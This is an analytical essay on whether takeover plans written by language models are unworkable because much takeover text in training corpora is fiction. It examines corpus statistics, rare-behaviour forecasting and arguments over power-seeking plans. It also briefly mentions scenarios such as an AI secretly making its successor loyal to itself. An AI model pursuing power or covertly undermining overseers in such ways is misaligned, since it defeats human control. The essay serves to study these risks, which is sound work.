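# Fiction in the rare text about seizing power, and what it does to plans written by language models

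## The claim and the argument it belongs to

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text by training on very large collections of human writing. People use them to write letters, software, and plans for things like weddings. The same models can also write plans for seizing power, unless their developers have trained them to refuse.

One argument about language models' plans for seizing power starts from the models' training data. "Takeover text" here means any text, factual or fictional, that describes a person, group or machine seizing control of a state, an institution or the world. Some of it is history, journalism or political science, but much of it is thrillers and science fiction, in which conspirators succeed when the plot requires it. A model that learned about takeovers mainly from such stories might write plans with high narrative plausibility (they read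 well as stories) and low workability (they would probably fail if someone carried them out). If the argument is right, these plans are less dangerous than they look, and anyone who judges them by reading them will overrate them. If it is wrong, people who rely on it may underestimate the danger.

### How a model assigns probabilities to a plan

Developers begin with what they call a base model, a model trained only to predict text. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an introductory essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this stage as training on an enormous amount of internet text until the model can read a passage and finish it. In more detail, the model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. After "The general surrounded the", the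 word "palace" might get a probability of 0.3, "city" 0.2 and "teapot" one in a million. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To sample a text, the program draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. A second run on the same prompt will usually give a different text. Sampling a plan means doing this with a prompt that calls for a plan, and the "plan distribution" is the probabilities the model assigns to all the plans it could write for that prompt.

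Fiction gets into a model's output because a prompt seldom settles what kind of document it belongs to. "The plan had five stages" could open a chapter of a thriller, a prosecutor's summary or a historian's account of a coup. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an essay that builds on the work of the pseudonymous writer Janus, describes the model's output in such a case as a weighted mixture over many processes that could have produced the text so far. One prompt therefore has many possible continuations, and the thriller's has some probability, as does the historian's.

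Any particular long text is extremely improbable, even an ordinary one. If each token of a 400-token plan to repaint a kitchen has a probability of one half, the whole plan has a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰. So a "rare plan" has to mean a plan from a class whose total probability is low.

Most people only use assistants, which developers make by training base models further. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed a "persona selection model" of this further training, in which the assistant is "something roughly like a character in an LLM-generated story". If this is right, the assistant could also show habits that the base model learned from stories, though Anthropic leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains.

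### Why anyone asks about rare plans

Developers test a model on a modest number of requests before releasing it to the public, who send it billions. Suppose one request in ten million leads a model to write a plan for taking control of something. A test with 10,000 requests has about one chance in a thousand of producing such a plan, while a billion requests from the public will produce about a hundred.

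In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given target behaviour. They found that the largest elicitation probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast behaviours, including power-seeking actions, at up to a thousand times the query volume they had tested.

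*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) formalises a related problem, which is to estimate how often a model's output will have a given property when its inputs are drawn from a given distribution. If the true frequency is above 1/n, drawing n samples and counting is good enough. Below that, the count will probably be zero, and another method is needed. The experiments cover only single output tokens, a much simpler case than a plan, and use inputs whose tokens are independent of one another. The model always outputs its top-scoring token, so how rare an output is depends only on how often the inputs that produce it occur.

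Both papers concern how often a model produces something, but the argument from fiction is about how often the thing would work. The first does not settle the second, since a forecast that a model will write a hundred takeover plans next year could be correct even if all hundred were nonsense.

### Three meanings of "tail"

Statisticians call the low-probability part of a distribution its tail. People discussing extreme plans use the word for the tails of at least three different distributions, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion.

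If forty documents in a collection of a million describe a seizure of power, those forty are rare text in a corpus. If one in ten million answers to the prompt "How should our town revise its parking rules?" proposes deposing the council, that answer is a rare output for a given prompt. Extreme real-world outcomes are events rather than text. Most coup attempts by officers changed little, for example, and the handful that remade a continent are the extreme outcomes.

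Text can be rare in the corpus, unlikely as a model's output, or about an extreme outcome, and one of these can be true without the others. If a user asks a model for a thriller about a coup, takeover text becomes the most likely output, however rare it is in the corpus. The October Revolution of 1917 was an extreme event, but many books describe it. A rare output can also be harmless, like an answer about parking in Latin verse. Below, an "extreme plan" is a plan that aims at an extreme outcome, whether or not the model was likely to write it.

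### The argument in steps

1. Most takeover text is fiction.
2. Authors build fictional schemes to serve a plot, and few of those schemes would work.
3. Language models do not separate narrative plausibility from workability.
4. So most of the extreme plans that people sample from language models would not work.

A little algebra helps to show where the weight rests. For some prompt, let f be the fraction of a model's takeover plans that follow fictional patterns. Let w₁ be the average workability of those plans and w₂ the average workability of the plans that follow the factual record. The average over everything the model writes is then

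w = f·w₁ + (1 − f)·w₂

Premise 2 makes w₁ small. Premise 1 is about the share of fiction in the corpus, which differs from f, and only premise 3 connects the two. If nothing in the model distinguishes a scheme that reads well from one that would work, adding "and it must really work" to the prompt will not lower f much, except perhaps by making the request sound less like the start of a novel.

Premises 1 and 2 can both be true while premise 3 is false. Suppose that most vivid descriptions of trials come from film and television, where witnesses break down and confess under questioning, and that this rarely happens in real trials. A model trained on those descriptions could still outline a hearing accurately for a nervous witness and write a tearful confession for a screenwriter. Many people can do both, including some who have never been inside a court. So showing that fiction dominates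 the training data on a subject cannot establish the conclusion by itself.

Premise 3 also covers two possibilities. The model may have nothing inside it that tracks whether a scheme would work, or it may have that information and not use it. For example, text that begins "Here is how my perpetual motion machine works" nearly always describes a machine that does not work, and a good predictor will write that text even if it knows the physics. A single plan sampled from a base model does not show which possibility is true. The difference shows once someone changes the prompt, ranks many samples or trains the model on results, because these methods can only bring into use information the model already has.

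The numbered argument also depends on an unstated premise that models make takeover plans only from text about takeovers. Their training data also covers payrolls, election law, shipping and how committees behave, and most of that material is non-fiction. A model able to combine such material could depart from the thrillers even if its training data contained no true account of a coup. How far models actually do this is an empirical question.

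The conclusion that most extreme plans would not work is weaker than it sounds, because seizing power is hard and most plans for it fail, whoever writes them. If w₁ is 1% and w₂ is 10%, figures chosen only for illustration, the average plan has a 1.9% chance of working when f is 0.9 and a 9.1% chance when f is 0.1. The conclusion is true in both cases, so the argument from fiction adds only the difference between 1.9% and 9.1%. Even a small share of workable plans can still be worrying if the total number of plans is large enough, or if someone can pick out the good ones.

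### Where the pieces come from

The numbered argument combines remarks that people have made separately, mostly on internet forums. The remark closest to premise 2 is in an answer to a LessWrong question, *Could simulating an AGI taking over the world actually lead ...* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability). The questioner had noticed that models asked to voice an AI's extreme opinions quickly start talking about wiping out humanity, and wondered whether a powerful enough model might write a detailed takeover plan or try to carry one out.

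The answerer agreed that models drift towards the theme at the slightest hint, and gave a sample written as a last blog entry by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. The narrator learns from a machine that every human institution will be crushed and property collectivised, and that the machine expects to merge with Google. The passage has atmosphere and a rather good closing line, but nobody in it does anything that could fail. This single sample was presumably picked because it was striking, so it illustrates the claim but supports it only weakly.

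The answerer then observed, in a parenthesis, that most stories are not intended as realistic plans, but that for a language model it is enough that one could imagine a story that was. The second point weakens the argument, because even if authors may never have meant their schemes to work, a model can produce text of a kind that no author wrote, including a story whose scheme happens to be sound. The answerer thought models trained purely on prediction were unlikely to take over the world on their own, partly because they are badly calibrated (their confidence does not match how often they are right). But a clever enough model might correct for that as it runs, and the answerer held that a story about a takeover could in principle lead to a real one.

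Another forum commenter argued by analogy that if a model acting as an agent had to decide whether to be a communist, what people have written for and against communism would surely influence it heavily, so what people have written about machine takeovers should influence a model deciding whether to attempt one. The commenter added, less confidently, that models may be more stuck than humans in the traditional ideas they have read, even where those ideas are flawed. Someone replied that a takeover attempt that began this way would probably be shallow role-play with no really new methods, and that people should instead fear a model with actual reasons to want power. The reply comes close to conclusion 4, but it assumes premise 3, that a model playing a villain will plan only as well as the villains it has read about.

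### Plans drawn at random

The best-known claim about extreme plans in general seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. It comes from Rob Bensinger's 2023 essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. Bensinger asks the reader to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write in some formal language, weighted by length. The reader knows only that carrying out the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as running emulations of human brains at high speed. Bensinger claims that carrying it out would, with very high probability, kill everyone.

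He gives three reasons. Succeeding at such a hard task usually takes knowledge and capabilities that are enough to do many other dangerous things. Whatever its goal, a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes possible threats. And humans are made of usable resources and are also a possible threat. On this view, the danger comes from the task, even if whatever carries it out has no malice.

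Bensinger considers only plans that work, whereas the argument from fiction concerns all the plans a language model writes, including those that would fail. Bensinger claims that a plan drawn at random from those that work, weighted by length, is almost certain to be deadly. According to the argument from fiction, a plan sampled from a language model is unlikely to work. Both claims can be true, because even if only one sampled plan in ten thousand would work, that one might or might not be deadly.

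Bensinger's claim and the argument from fiction conflict over what language models are like. Bensinger extends his claim to systems trained to imitate people, if they ever become capable enough. He expects most successful imitators to be alien processes that are good at imitation, rather than humans with some noise added. The argument from fiction requires the model's plans to stay close to human writing, including its faults. Bensinger concedes in a footnote that random plans are not a particularly good approximation of machine-learning systems. He argues there that people trust human plans because they are weak or because human brains produce them, and he expects neither reason to apply to AI indefinitely.

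Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, criticized the approximation itself in a reply that Bensinger copied into the discussion under the LessWrong version of the essay. Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. Pope objected that this is nothing like picking at random among all the networks that make few errors. He added that human plans don't look like random plans either, although evolution and learning are also layers of search. A defender answered that training still samples at random, only with a different bias. Pope replied that any process fits that description, so the word "random" adds no information until somebody states the bias and shows how it differs from the bias of human learning.

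Pope also holds that training on human data gives networks somewhat human-like biases. This supports the argument from fiction by keeping the model's plans close to human writing, as the argument requires. It also weakens the argument, because people can tell a heist film from a burglary, and the more a model resembles the people it learned from, the more surprising it would be if it lacked that one ability.

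Another commenter on the essay doubted the claim even on its own terms, seeing no reason why deadly plans should dominate when plans are weighted by simplicity and only have to succeed. Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, thought the framing obscured the real worry, agents that pursue goals. Someone else agreed with Ngo that the essay needed more testing on newcomers but defended its emphasis, arguing that the pull towards gathering power is a property of the problems rather than of agency.

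Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on why AI systems might seek power, disputes exactly that in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Any statement about "most plans", he argues, assumes a distribution over plans, and the distribution comes from whatever generates and chooses them. Someone who locates the danger in the task has tacitly assumed a planner of one kind:

f(Plans) = the plan p with the highest SuccessProbability(p)

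A planner that refused to lie would choose differently from the same set of plans. It might succeed less often, and Turner calls this loss in success probability the alignment tax. The world determines the size of the loss, but planners can differ in whether they accept it. Turner still allows a weaker conjecture, that optimising hard for success tends to produce planners that choose dangerous plans, largely because such plans are so plentiful.

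Turner's demand applies equally to the argument from fiction, because "most extreme plans are unworkable" is also a statement about most plans. It has a definite meaning only for a particular model, prompt and way of sampling, and changing any of these can change whether it is true.

A commenter on Turner's post replied with a comparison from physics. Two containers of gas stand side by side with an open door between them, and someone slides the door shut. Almost no arrangement of the particles has more than 55% of them on one side, which explains why the person will not end up with such an arrangement, even though an extremely fast door that let particles through in only one direction could in principle produce one. The commenter suggested that plans might be similar, and that counting the possibilities might be a good first explanation after all, but took no firm view. Turner disagreed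 somewhat, maintaining that the problem could not lie in the space of possibilities independently of how anyone draws from it.

Applied to takeovers, the gas comparison explains failure without reference to fiction, because nearly every sequence of steps that anyone could write down would fail to seize power. The novels matter only if a model's takeover plans fail more often than its plans for equally hard undertakings that novelists have rarely written about.

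## How much of the text about takeovers is fiction

The first premise of the argument from fiction is that most text about takeovers is fiction. Nobody appears to have published a count to test this, but researchers have measured the overall share of fiction in some training corpora. From that share, one can calculate how much more often fiction would have to describe takeovers than non-fiction does for the premise to be true, and then judge whether a difference of that size is believable.

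### Fiction on the web

Most training text comes from the web, usually from the Common Crawl foundation's archive of pages, which aren't labeled by subject or genre. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, a tool that labels each page with one of 24 topics, such as politics or health, and one of 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial. They had one language model label a million pages and a much larger one relabel some of them. They then trained a small model to imitate the labels and ran it over a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens.

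The format nearest to fiction is "creative writing", which covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics. It makes up 1.9% of the tokens. Developers usually filter such a corpus again for quality. The FineWeb-Edu filter, which keeps pages that a model rates as educational, lowers the share of creative writing to 1.3%. The DCLM filter, which keeps pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, raises it to 5.4%.

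| Percentage of tokens | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (format) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| News articles (format) | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Essays, memoirs and long reads (format) | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Encyclopaedia-style articles (format) | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing (format) | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Comment sections (format) | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
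| Politics (topic) | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Literature (topic) | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 |

The literature topic, at 4.9%, covers literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy, so its share is not a second, higher estimate of fiction. WebOrganizer's definitions classify a story by its subject, so a chapter of a thriller about a coup would probably be classified under politics.

The label "narrative" is also easy to misread. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained models on a different web corpus sorted by register, the linguist's term for a variety of text tied to a situation. They describe their narrative class as news and blogs, and news makes up about 404 billion of its 545 billion tokens. Their table has no separate class for fiction.

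It does have a class for song lyrics and poems, with 20 billion tokens, or about 0.7% of the total across the nine main registers. If verse is equally common in WebOrganizer's corpus, more than a third of the "creative writing" there is verse rather than stories, and prose fiction is closer to 1.2% of the corpus. This is a rough inference from one corpus to another.

Classification errors add to the uncertainty. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident of the format, the small model agreed with it 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time for the format with the lowest agreement. Even rare mistakes matter for a category as small as creative writing. If the small model mislabeled 0.5% of the other tokens as creative writing, those tokens would make up about a quarter of the 1.9%.

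### Fiction in collections of books

Developers also train on books, where fiction is far more common. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. According to his article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Reisner extracted ISBNs from about 190,000 entries and looked them up in an online database. This method left some 20,000 books unidentified and counted some reissues twice. He also counted titles, so fiction's share of the tokens could be different.

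Some early models depended on novels even more. Roland and So recount that OpenAI trained the first GPT on BookCorpus, which contains about seven thousand novels, many of them in popular genres such as romance and fantasy. Google trained BERT on the same novels and English Wikipedia.

Books are a small part of more recent corpora, though. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus assembled at the chip company NVIDIA, with about 1,219 billion tokens of English text. Books supplied 35 billion of those tokens, or 2.9%, and most of them came from Books3, the collection that Reisner examined. If a third of Books3 is fiction and, generously, everything in the other three book datasets is too, books contribute about 18 billion tokens of fiction. If crawled pages are 1.9% creative writing, they add another 17 billion, and fiction makes up roughly 2.8% of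 the English corpus.

A model also doesn't train on sources in quite the proportions found in the corpus, because developers can sample some sources more heavily than others. The sampling method that did best in Parmar and colleagues' English tests spreads training more evenly across sources, so small sources such as books make up a larger share of the training than of the corpus.

### How much likelier fiction would have to be

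Let s be the share of a corpus that is fiction. Let p₁ be the chance that a piece of fiction is takeover text, and p₂ the same chance for a piece of non-fiction. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of fiction to non-fiction within takeover text is

fiction : non-fiction = s/(1 − s) × p₁/p₂

Fiction makes up half of takeover text when this ratio equals one, which happens when p₁/p₂ = (1 − s)/s. At a fiction share of 1.9%, a fictional document would have to be about 52 times as likely as a non-fictional one to describe a takeover. That factor is about 76 at the 1.3% share left after FineWeb-Edu filtering, about 18 at the 5.4% left after DCLM filtering, and about 34 at the 2.8% in the mixed corpus with books.

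The next table gives the share of takeover text that would be fiction for several values of p₁/p₂.

| Fiction is this many times likelier to describe a takeover | Fiction is 1.3% of corpus | 1.9% | 5.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 9% | 22% |
| 20 | 21% | 28% | 53% |
| 50 | 40% | 49% | 74% |
| 100 | 57% | 66% | 85% |

Half is also the lowest share that could count as "most". For fiction to make up nine tenths of takeover text, the ratios would have to be nine times as large, about 465 at the 1.9% share.

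The published shares are measured in tokens, so the calculation applies to tokens rather than documents. If stories on the web are twice as long as other pages, fiction is under 1% of documents. A fictional document would then have to be about a hundred times as likely as other documents to describe a takeover for half of the takeover documents to be fiction.

The threshold is much lower for books. If a third of a library's titles are novels, fiction supplies half of the takeover books once a novel is twice as likely as a work of non-fiction to contain a takeover. That ratio seems easy to reach, because cookery, self-help and computing manuals fill a good part of the non-fiction shelves. The premise may well be true of a library, so it will seem obvious to someone who pictures training data as one.

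A factor of 52 seems high for the web, because people do seize power in real life, and journalists and historians write about it at length. Ratios that large do exist for subjects that are imaginary or rare in life. Dragons, and amateur detectives who solve murders, must appear hundreds of times as often in fiction as in non-fiction.

Politics makes up 7.9% of the corpus. If one in a hundred tokens under that topic belongs to takeover text, those tokens make up about 0.08% of the corpus, not counting pages about history, law or business. For fiction to match that, about one in 24 tokens of all creative writing, including love poems and song lyrics, would have to come from a story about a takeover. The required share would be one in 15 after the FineWeb-Edu filter and one in 44 after the DCLM filter.

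One in 24 looks high for the creative writing people post online, even though usurpers and evil empires are common in fantasy and science fiction. One in 44 is more plausible. But the starting figure, that one political token in a hundred concerns a takeover, is a guess, and the other figures scale with it. If it were one in a thousand, only one token in 240 of creative writing would need to concern a takeover, and the premise would look rather likely.

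The closest thing to evidence comes from Parmar and colleagues, who classified documents from more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots by subject and type of text. Most of the documents under "sensitive subjects", which include war and protests, were news articles. That category is much broader than takeovers, but the result suggests that most web text about violent politics is reporting.

The same documents often score high for toxicity, so a developer who filters out toxic pages may discard real reports of coups. It is hard to guess whether the filter would discard as many violent thrillers.

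### Non-fiction about seizures of power

The factual record of human takeovers is long. It includes histories of revolutions and usurpations, news of coups and attempted coups, and political science that compares them. It also includes trial records, reports from commissions of inquiry, and the memoirs that surviving plotters often write. The definition of takeover text covers institutions too, so financial journalism about a hostile bid for a company counts, as does a local news story about a faction capturing a school board.

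Much of this text describes a seizure of power without explaining it. A news agency may report only that soldiers occupied the broadcaster overnight and that the president's whereabouts are unknown, while a novelist can spend two hundred pages on how the soldiers got in. If "takeover text" means only text that lays out a scheme step by step, most news reports are excluded, and the ratio p₁/p₂ could be much higher than for text that merely mentions a takeover. The argument from fiction probably needs this narrower definition, since a model learning to write plans would learn more from text that includes the steps. Full histories and court records would still count as nonfiction takeover text, but there are fewer of them than news reports.

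Counting only "creative writing" also misses text that retells, discusses or transcribes fiction. A thriller's plot summary in an encyclopaedia counts as encyclopaedic text, a viewer's complaint about a film's ending as a user review, and an argument about which rebel betrayed the emperor as part of a comment section. WebOrganizer puts film transcripts in the same category as transcripts of court hearings. All of these can describe a fictional scheme, and a plot summary does so in the condensed style of a plan.

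Entertainment, games and literature make up 16% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus. If a fifth of that text retold invented plots, which is another guess, the fictional share would rise from 1.9% to about 5%, and the required ratio would fall from 52 to about 19. The amount of this material also depends on the filter. FineWeb-Edu cuts entertainment from 8.1% of tokens to 1.6%, while DCLM leaves it at 8.8%.

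Some non-fiction also describes invented schemes. Conspiracy theorists write at length about secret groups that control governments, and they present it as fact. Prosecutors in show trials have read out detailed plots that never existed. Nobody ever tried these schemes in practice. According to Premise 2, schemes in fiction are unworkable because of the demands of plot. Conspiracy theorists have different reasons for inventing schemes, so their text may mislead a model in some other way. Whether a scheme is invented or real usually matches whether the text is fiction or non-fiction, but the first distinction may matter more for the average workability of the schemes a model reads about.

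### Machine takeovers

No machine has ever taken over a state or the world, so every account of one doing so is invented, but not every account is fiction. Researchers write papers about how an AI system might escape control, forecasters publish scenarios, and columnists argue with both. These writers mean to describe something that could happen, and critics attack them when a step looks implausible, which seldom happens to film-makers.

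*AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, is written as a story in which a system named Agent-4 secretly works to make its successor loyal to itself. Someone sorting pages by format could reasonably put it under either creative writing or essays.

The best-known number about AI text in a training corpus comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether text about AI shapes the behaviour of models trained on it. To build a comparison corpus without such text, the researchers removed every document that matched a blocklist. The list flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for a later stage of training.

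The 9.30% is the share of the corpus that matched a broad list of terms, so it doesn't measure how much text is about takeovers, or even about hostile machines. A document matched if it contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "LLM", or if it combined a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", with a negative one, such as "dangerous". Tice and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than miss something. They tuned the list to catch all 230 of their hand-labelled examples of machines or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the corpus. The documents it caught were mainly technical texts, articles and essays on science, software, biology and military or government matters. One was a news report of a university discussion on the ethics of military AI, illustrated with a robot that looks for land mines.

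The figure does set a loose upper limit on the amount of AI takeover text. A list that catches nearly all negative portrayals of AI should catch nearly all text about AI takeover, so such text makes up less than about a tenth of the corpus, and probably far less. Tice and colleagues trained on the DCLM corpus. If creative writing is about 5.4% of that corpus, as it is in WebOrganizer's filtered sample, then at least two fifths of the flagged text is not fiction, even if all the creative writing matched the list, which is implausible. Neither limit establishes what fraction of the AI takeover text itself is fiction.

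*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) gives a partial count of why machines in science fiction make problematic decisions. It collects 13,058 moments involving an AI or robot from 783 works and uses a language model to tag the reasons. The most common were misinterpreted directives (14.8%), utilitarian calculation (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1% and strategic advantage for 0.3%.

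Machines that simply want power thus seem to be a minority even in this literature. But the tags record the machine's reason rather than the outcome, and a computer that misreads its orders can still end up in control of the ship. A model assigned the tags, so their accuracy depends on that model.

Developers can also change the balance by adding generated documents to the training data. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, in which an AI faces a choice and behaves well or badly. The documents take many forms, including research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction passages. Such documents made up about 1% of the training data for two of their models, which may well be more than all the AI takeover text that people have written on the web. Anyone counting by format would class the news articles as journalism, although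 the events they report never happened.

The fictional share of text about human seizures of power is an open question, though the factual record is large. There is no factual record of machine takeovers, so accounts of them are all invented, and the open question is what share are stories rather than attempts at forecasting. An average over both kinds of takeover would hide this difference and would depend mostly on how much text about each the corpus contained.

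### A count that would settle it

A direct count could start from two existing datasets. Wettig and colleagues released their annotated corpus, and *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, contains 24 trillion tokens, with every document labelled by topic, format, complexity and quality. Anyone can select documents from it with simple database-style filters. Neither set of labels has a category for takeovers, so someone would have to add one.

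To make the count, researchers would first search broadly for candidate documents with keywords and a classifier, then check a random sample of the rest to estimate how much the search had missed. People, or a model that people had checked, would then answer several questions about each candidate. Does it describe a person, group or machine seizing control? Did the event happen? Does the writer present it as fact, forecast or invention, or is the writer retelling someone else's invention? Does the text give the steps of the scheme or only its outcome? Keeping the answers separate would let readers compute the share under whichever definition they need.

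A random sample of 400 takeover documents would be enough to estimate the fictional share to within about five percentage points. Most of the work would be finding them. If one document in a thousand is about takeovers, collecting 400 means searching about 400,000.

Software could sort much of this text into fiction and nonfiction. In *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, Piper and Zhou (2024) trained classifiers to separate imaginary stories from true ones using the frequencies of broad classes of words. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of the fiction a classifier finds with the share of its "fiction" labels that are correct. A perfect score is 1. F1 was 0.97 for contemporary books and 0.89 for single pages from a historical library. A neural model scored 0.80 when given one sentence and 0.90 when given five. Fiction is recognizable largely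 by its words for body parts, such as eyes and hands, and its verbs of sensing, such as seeing and touching.

Scores like these come from collections with a large proportion of fiction, and they would mislead on raw web text. A classifier that recognises 90% of fiction and wrongly flags 10% of non-fiction does well when half the documents are fiction. In a corpus with 1.9% fiction, only about 15% of what it flags would be fiction. The sensible order is to find the takeover text first and sort it by genre afterwards. If t is the rate at which the classifier recognises fiction, e the rate at which it wrongly flags non-fiction, and o the share it flags, then the true share is

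(o − e)/(t − e)

With t at 90% and e at 10%, a flagged share of 40% means a true share of 37.5%.

The correction works only if t and e have been measured on takeover text, which classifiers may misjudge. Piper and Zhou asked GPT-4 for a hundred invented stories that used many historical dates, dealt with social groups instead of individuals, and left out people's bodies. A classifier trained on contemporary books recognised none of them as fiction, and only about two thirds of the stories GPT-4 wrote without those instructions. A classifier trained on folk tales recognised nearly all of both kinds, so the failure came from the choice of training examples. But an imaginary history of a coup would probably also be full of dates and factions and rarely describe faces, so a classifier could mistake it for fact. It could also mistake a reporter's account of a real coup for fiction if the account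 included physical details, such as a colonel sweating in a stairwell.

Even a careful count would apply only to the corpus it was made on. Parmar and colleagues note that most leading developers do not disclose how they build their training sets. In WebOrganizer's corpus, switching quality filters alone quadrupled the share of creative writing.

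## How stories change the mechanics of a scheme

Whether most takeover text is fiction matters only if fictional schemes are bad schemes. Premise 2 of the argument is that they are, because authors design them to serve a plot. A novelist needs a scheme that keeps people reading, and several of the features that do this make a plan worse.

### What a plot needs

A seizure of power that met no resistance would make a dull novel, so novelists supply resistance. According to *Biases Of Fiction*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, fictional people fight more readily for what they want than real people do, especially when someone resists, and they clash openly more often. Real plotters usually do better without a fight. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) collected attempts by soldiers and officials to unseat a country's leader and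 observed that most are bloodless.

Authors also need reversals, such as an ally who turns out to be a traitor or a prisoner who wanted to be captured. A scheme with a good reversal usually depends on someone doing an unlikely thing at exactly the right time. Anyone planning a real operation tries to remove such dependencies and allows time for delays.

A reader can keep track of perhaps a dozen characters, but seizing a state involves thousands of people. Most of them have no part in the plot and have to decide on the morning of the coup whose orders to follow. In a novel, a general can bring the army along by persuading one colonel. According to the post on Hanson's blog, fictional conversations are mostly between two people and get to the point. Such scenes are easy to follow, but they leave out nearly everyone whose cooperation the plotters would need.

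According to the same list, motives and plans drive events more in fiction than in life, and chance and large social forces drive them less. Readers find it more satisfying when a government falls because a general outwitted a minister than when it falls because of a bad harvest and a rumour. In a plan modelled on a novel, cleverness would therefore seem to produce results that really depended on circumstances outside anyone's control.

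Stories skip the dull parts of a scheme. A writer can say "Three weeks later, everything was ready," but most of the work may happen in those three weeks, along with most of the chances for it to go wrong. Somebody has to pay and feed the people involved, one of them may fall ill, and another's cousin may reveal the plan.

Fiction also affects how schemes end. A villain's scheme usually has to come close to success to create suspense, then fail so that the book isn't too bleak. In Frederick Forsyth's *The Day of the Jackal* (1971), a group that wants to bring down the French government hires a man to shoot President de Gaulle. The assassin evades a national manhunt, gets his shot, and misses because the president leans forward to kiss a veteran. Heroes who overthrow a tyrant tend to have good luck instead. Hanson adds that stories reward good acts more often than life does, so the success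 of a fictional scheme depends a good deal on who carries it out, which makes thrillers a poor guide to which schemes work.

### The one branch a story follows

Suppose that a scheme has twelve steps, that each has an 80% chance of succeeding, and that the steps are independent, so success at one makes success at another no more likely. The chance that all twelve succeed is

0.8¹² ≈ 0.069

or about 7%. Each step looks like a good bet, and a reader who checks them one at a time may find nothing to object to.

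| What happens to the scheme | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Fails at one of the first three steps | 48.8% |
| Fails at one of steps 4 to 11 | 42.6% |
| Fails at the last step | 1.7% |
| Succeeds | 6.9% |

Nearly half of the attempts end within three steps, and few people would write a novel about those. Stories of a successful takeover come from the 6.9% of attempts in which all twelve steps work, and stories of a villain stopped at the last moment come from the 1.7% in which the first eleven work and the twelfth fails. Someone who estimated the reliability of a single step from these stories would put it between 92% and 100%, when the true figure is 80%.

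Real planners keep fallbacks, which the example leaves out. If every step allows a second independent try, each step's chance of success rises from 80% to 96%, and the whole scheme's from 7% to about 61%. The steps of a real scheme also tend to succeed or fail together. If everything depended on one fact, such as whether the army was already disaffected, all twelve steps might succeed 80% of the time. So 7% is not an estimate for takeovers in general. But whatever the true odds are, an author tells only one of the ways the scheme could go, and chooses it because it is interesting.

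### Why added detail convinces people

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a series of experiments on what they called the conjunction fallacy. A conjunction is a claim that two things are both true, and it cannot be more probable than either of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 undergraduates a description of a woman named Linda that made her sound like an activist. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

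The experiments closest to takeover plans dealt with forecasts. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The professionals therefore rated the longer story more than three times as likely as an event it contained. Students similarly gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood in North America that would drown more than a thousand people and 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

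Much of the effect seems to come from causes and motives. In one group of students, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the age belonged to a second, unrelated man. Other students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a secretive businessman by likelihood. One group read "He killed one of his employees" and ranked it lower, on average, than a different group ranked the same killing when told he had done it to stop the employee talking to the police.

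Thriller writers routinely add causes and motives, which can make a scheme more believable but can't make the whole sequence more probable. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge by scenarios will favour an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding. They will underestimate an equally probable outcome that can happen in many ways, each unlikely, such as a careful plan failing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, applied the lesson to futurists in *Conjunction Fallacy* and suggested counting the details in their predictions.

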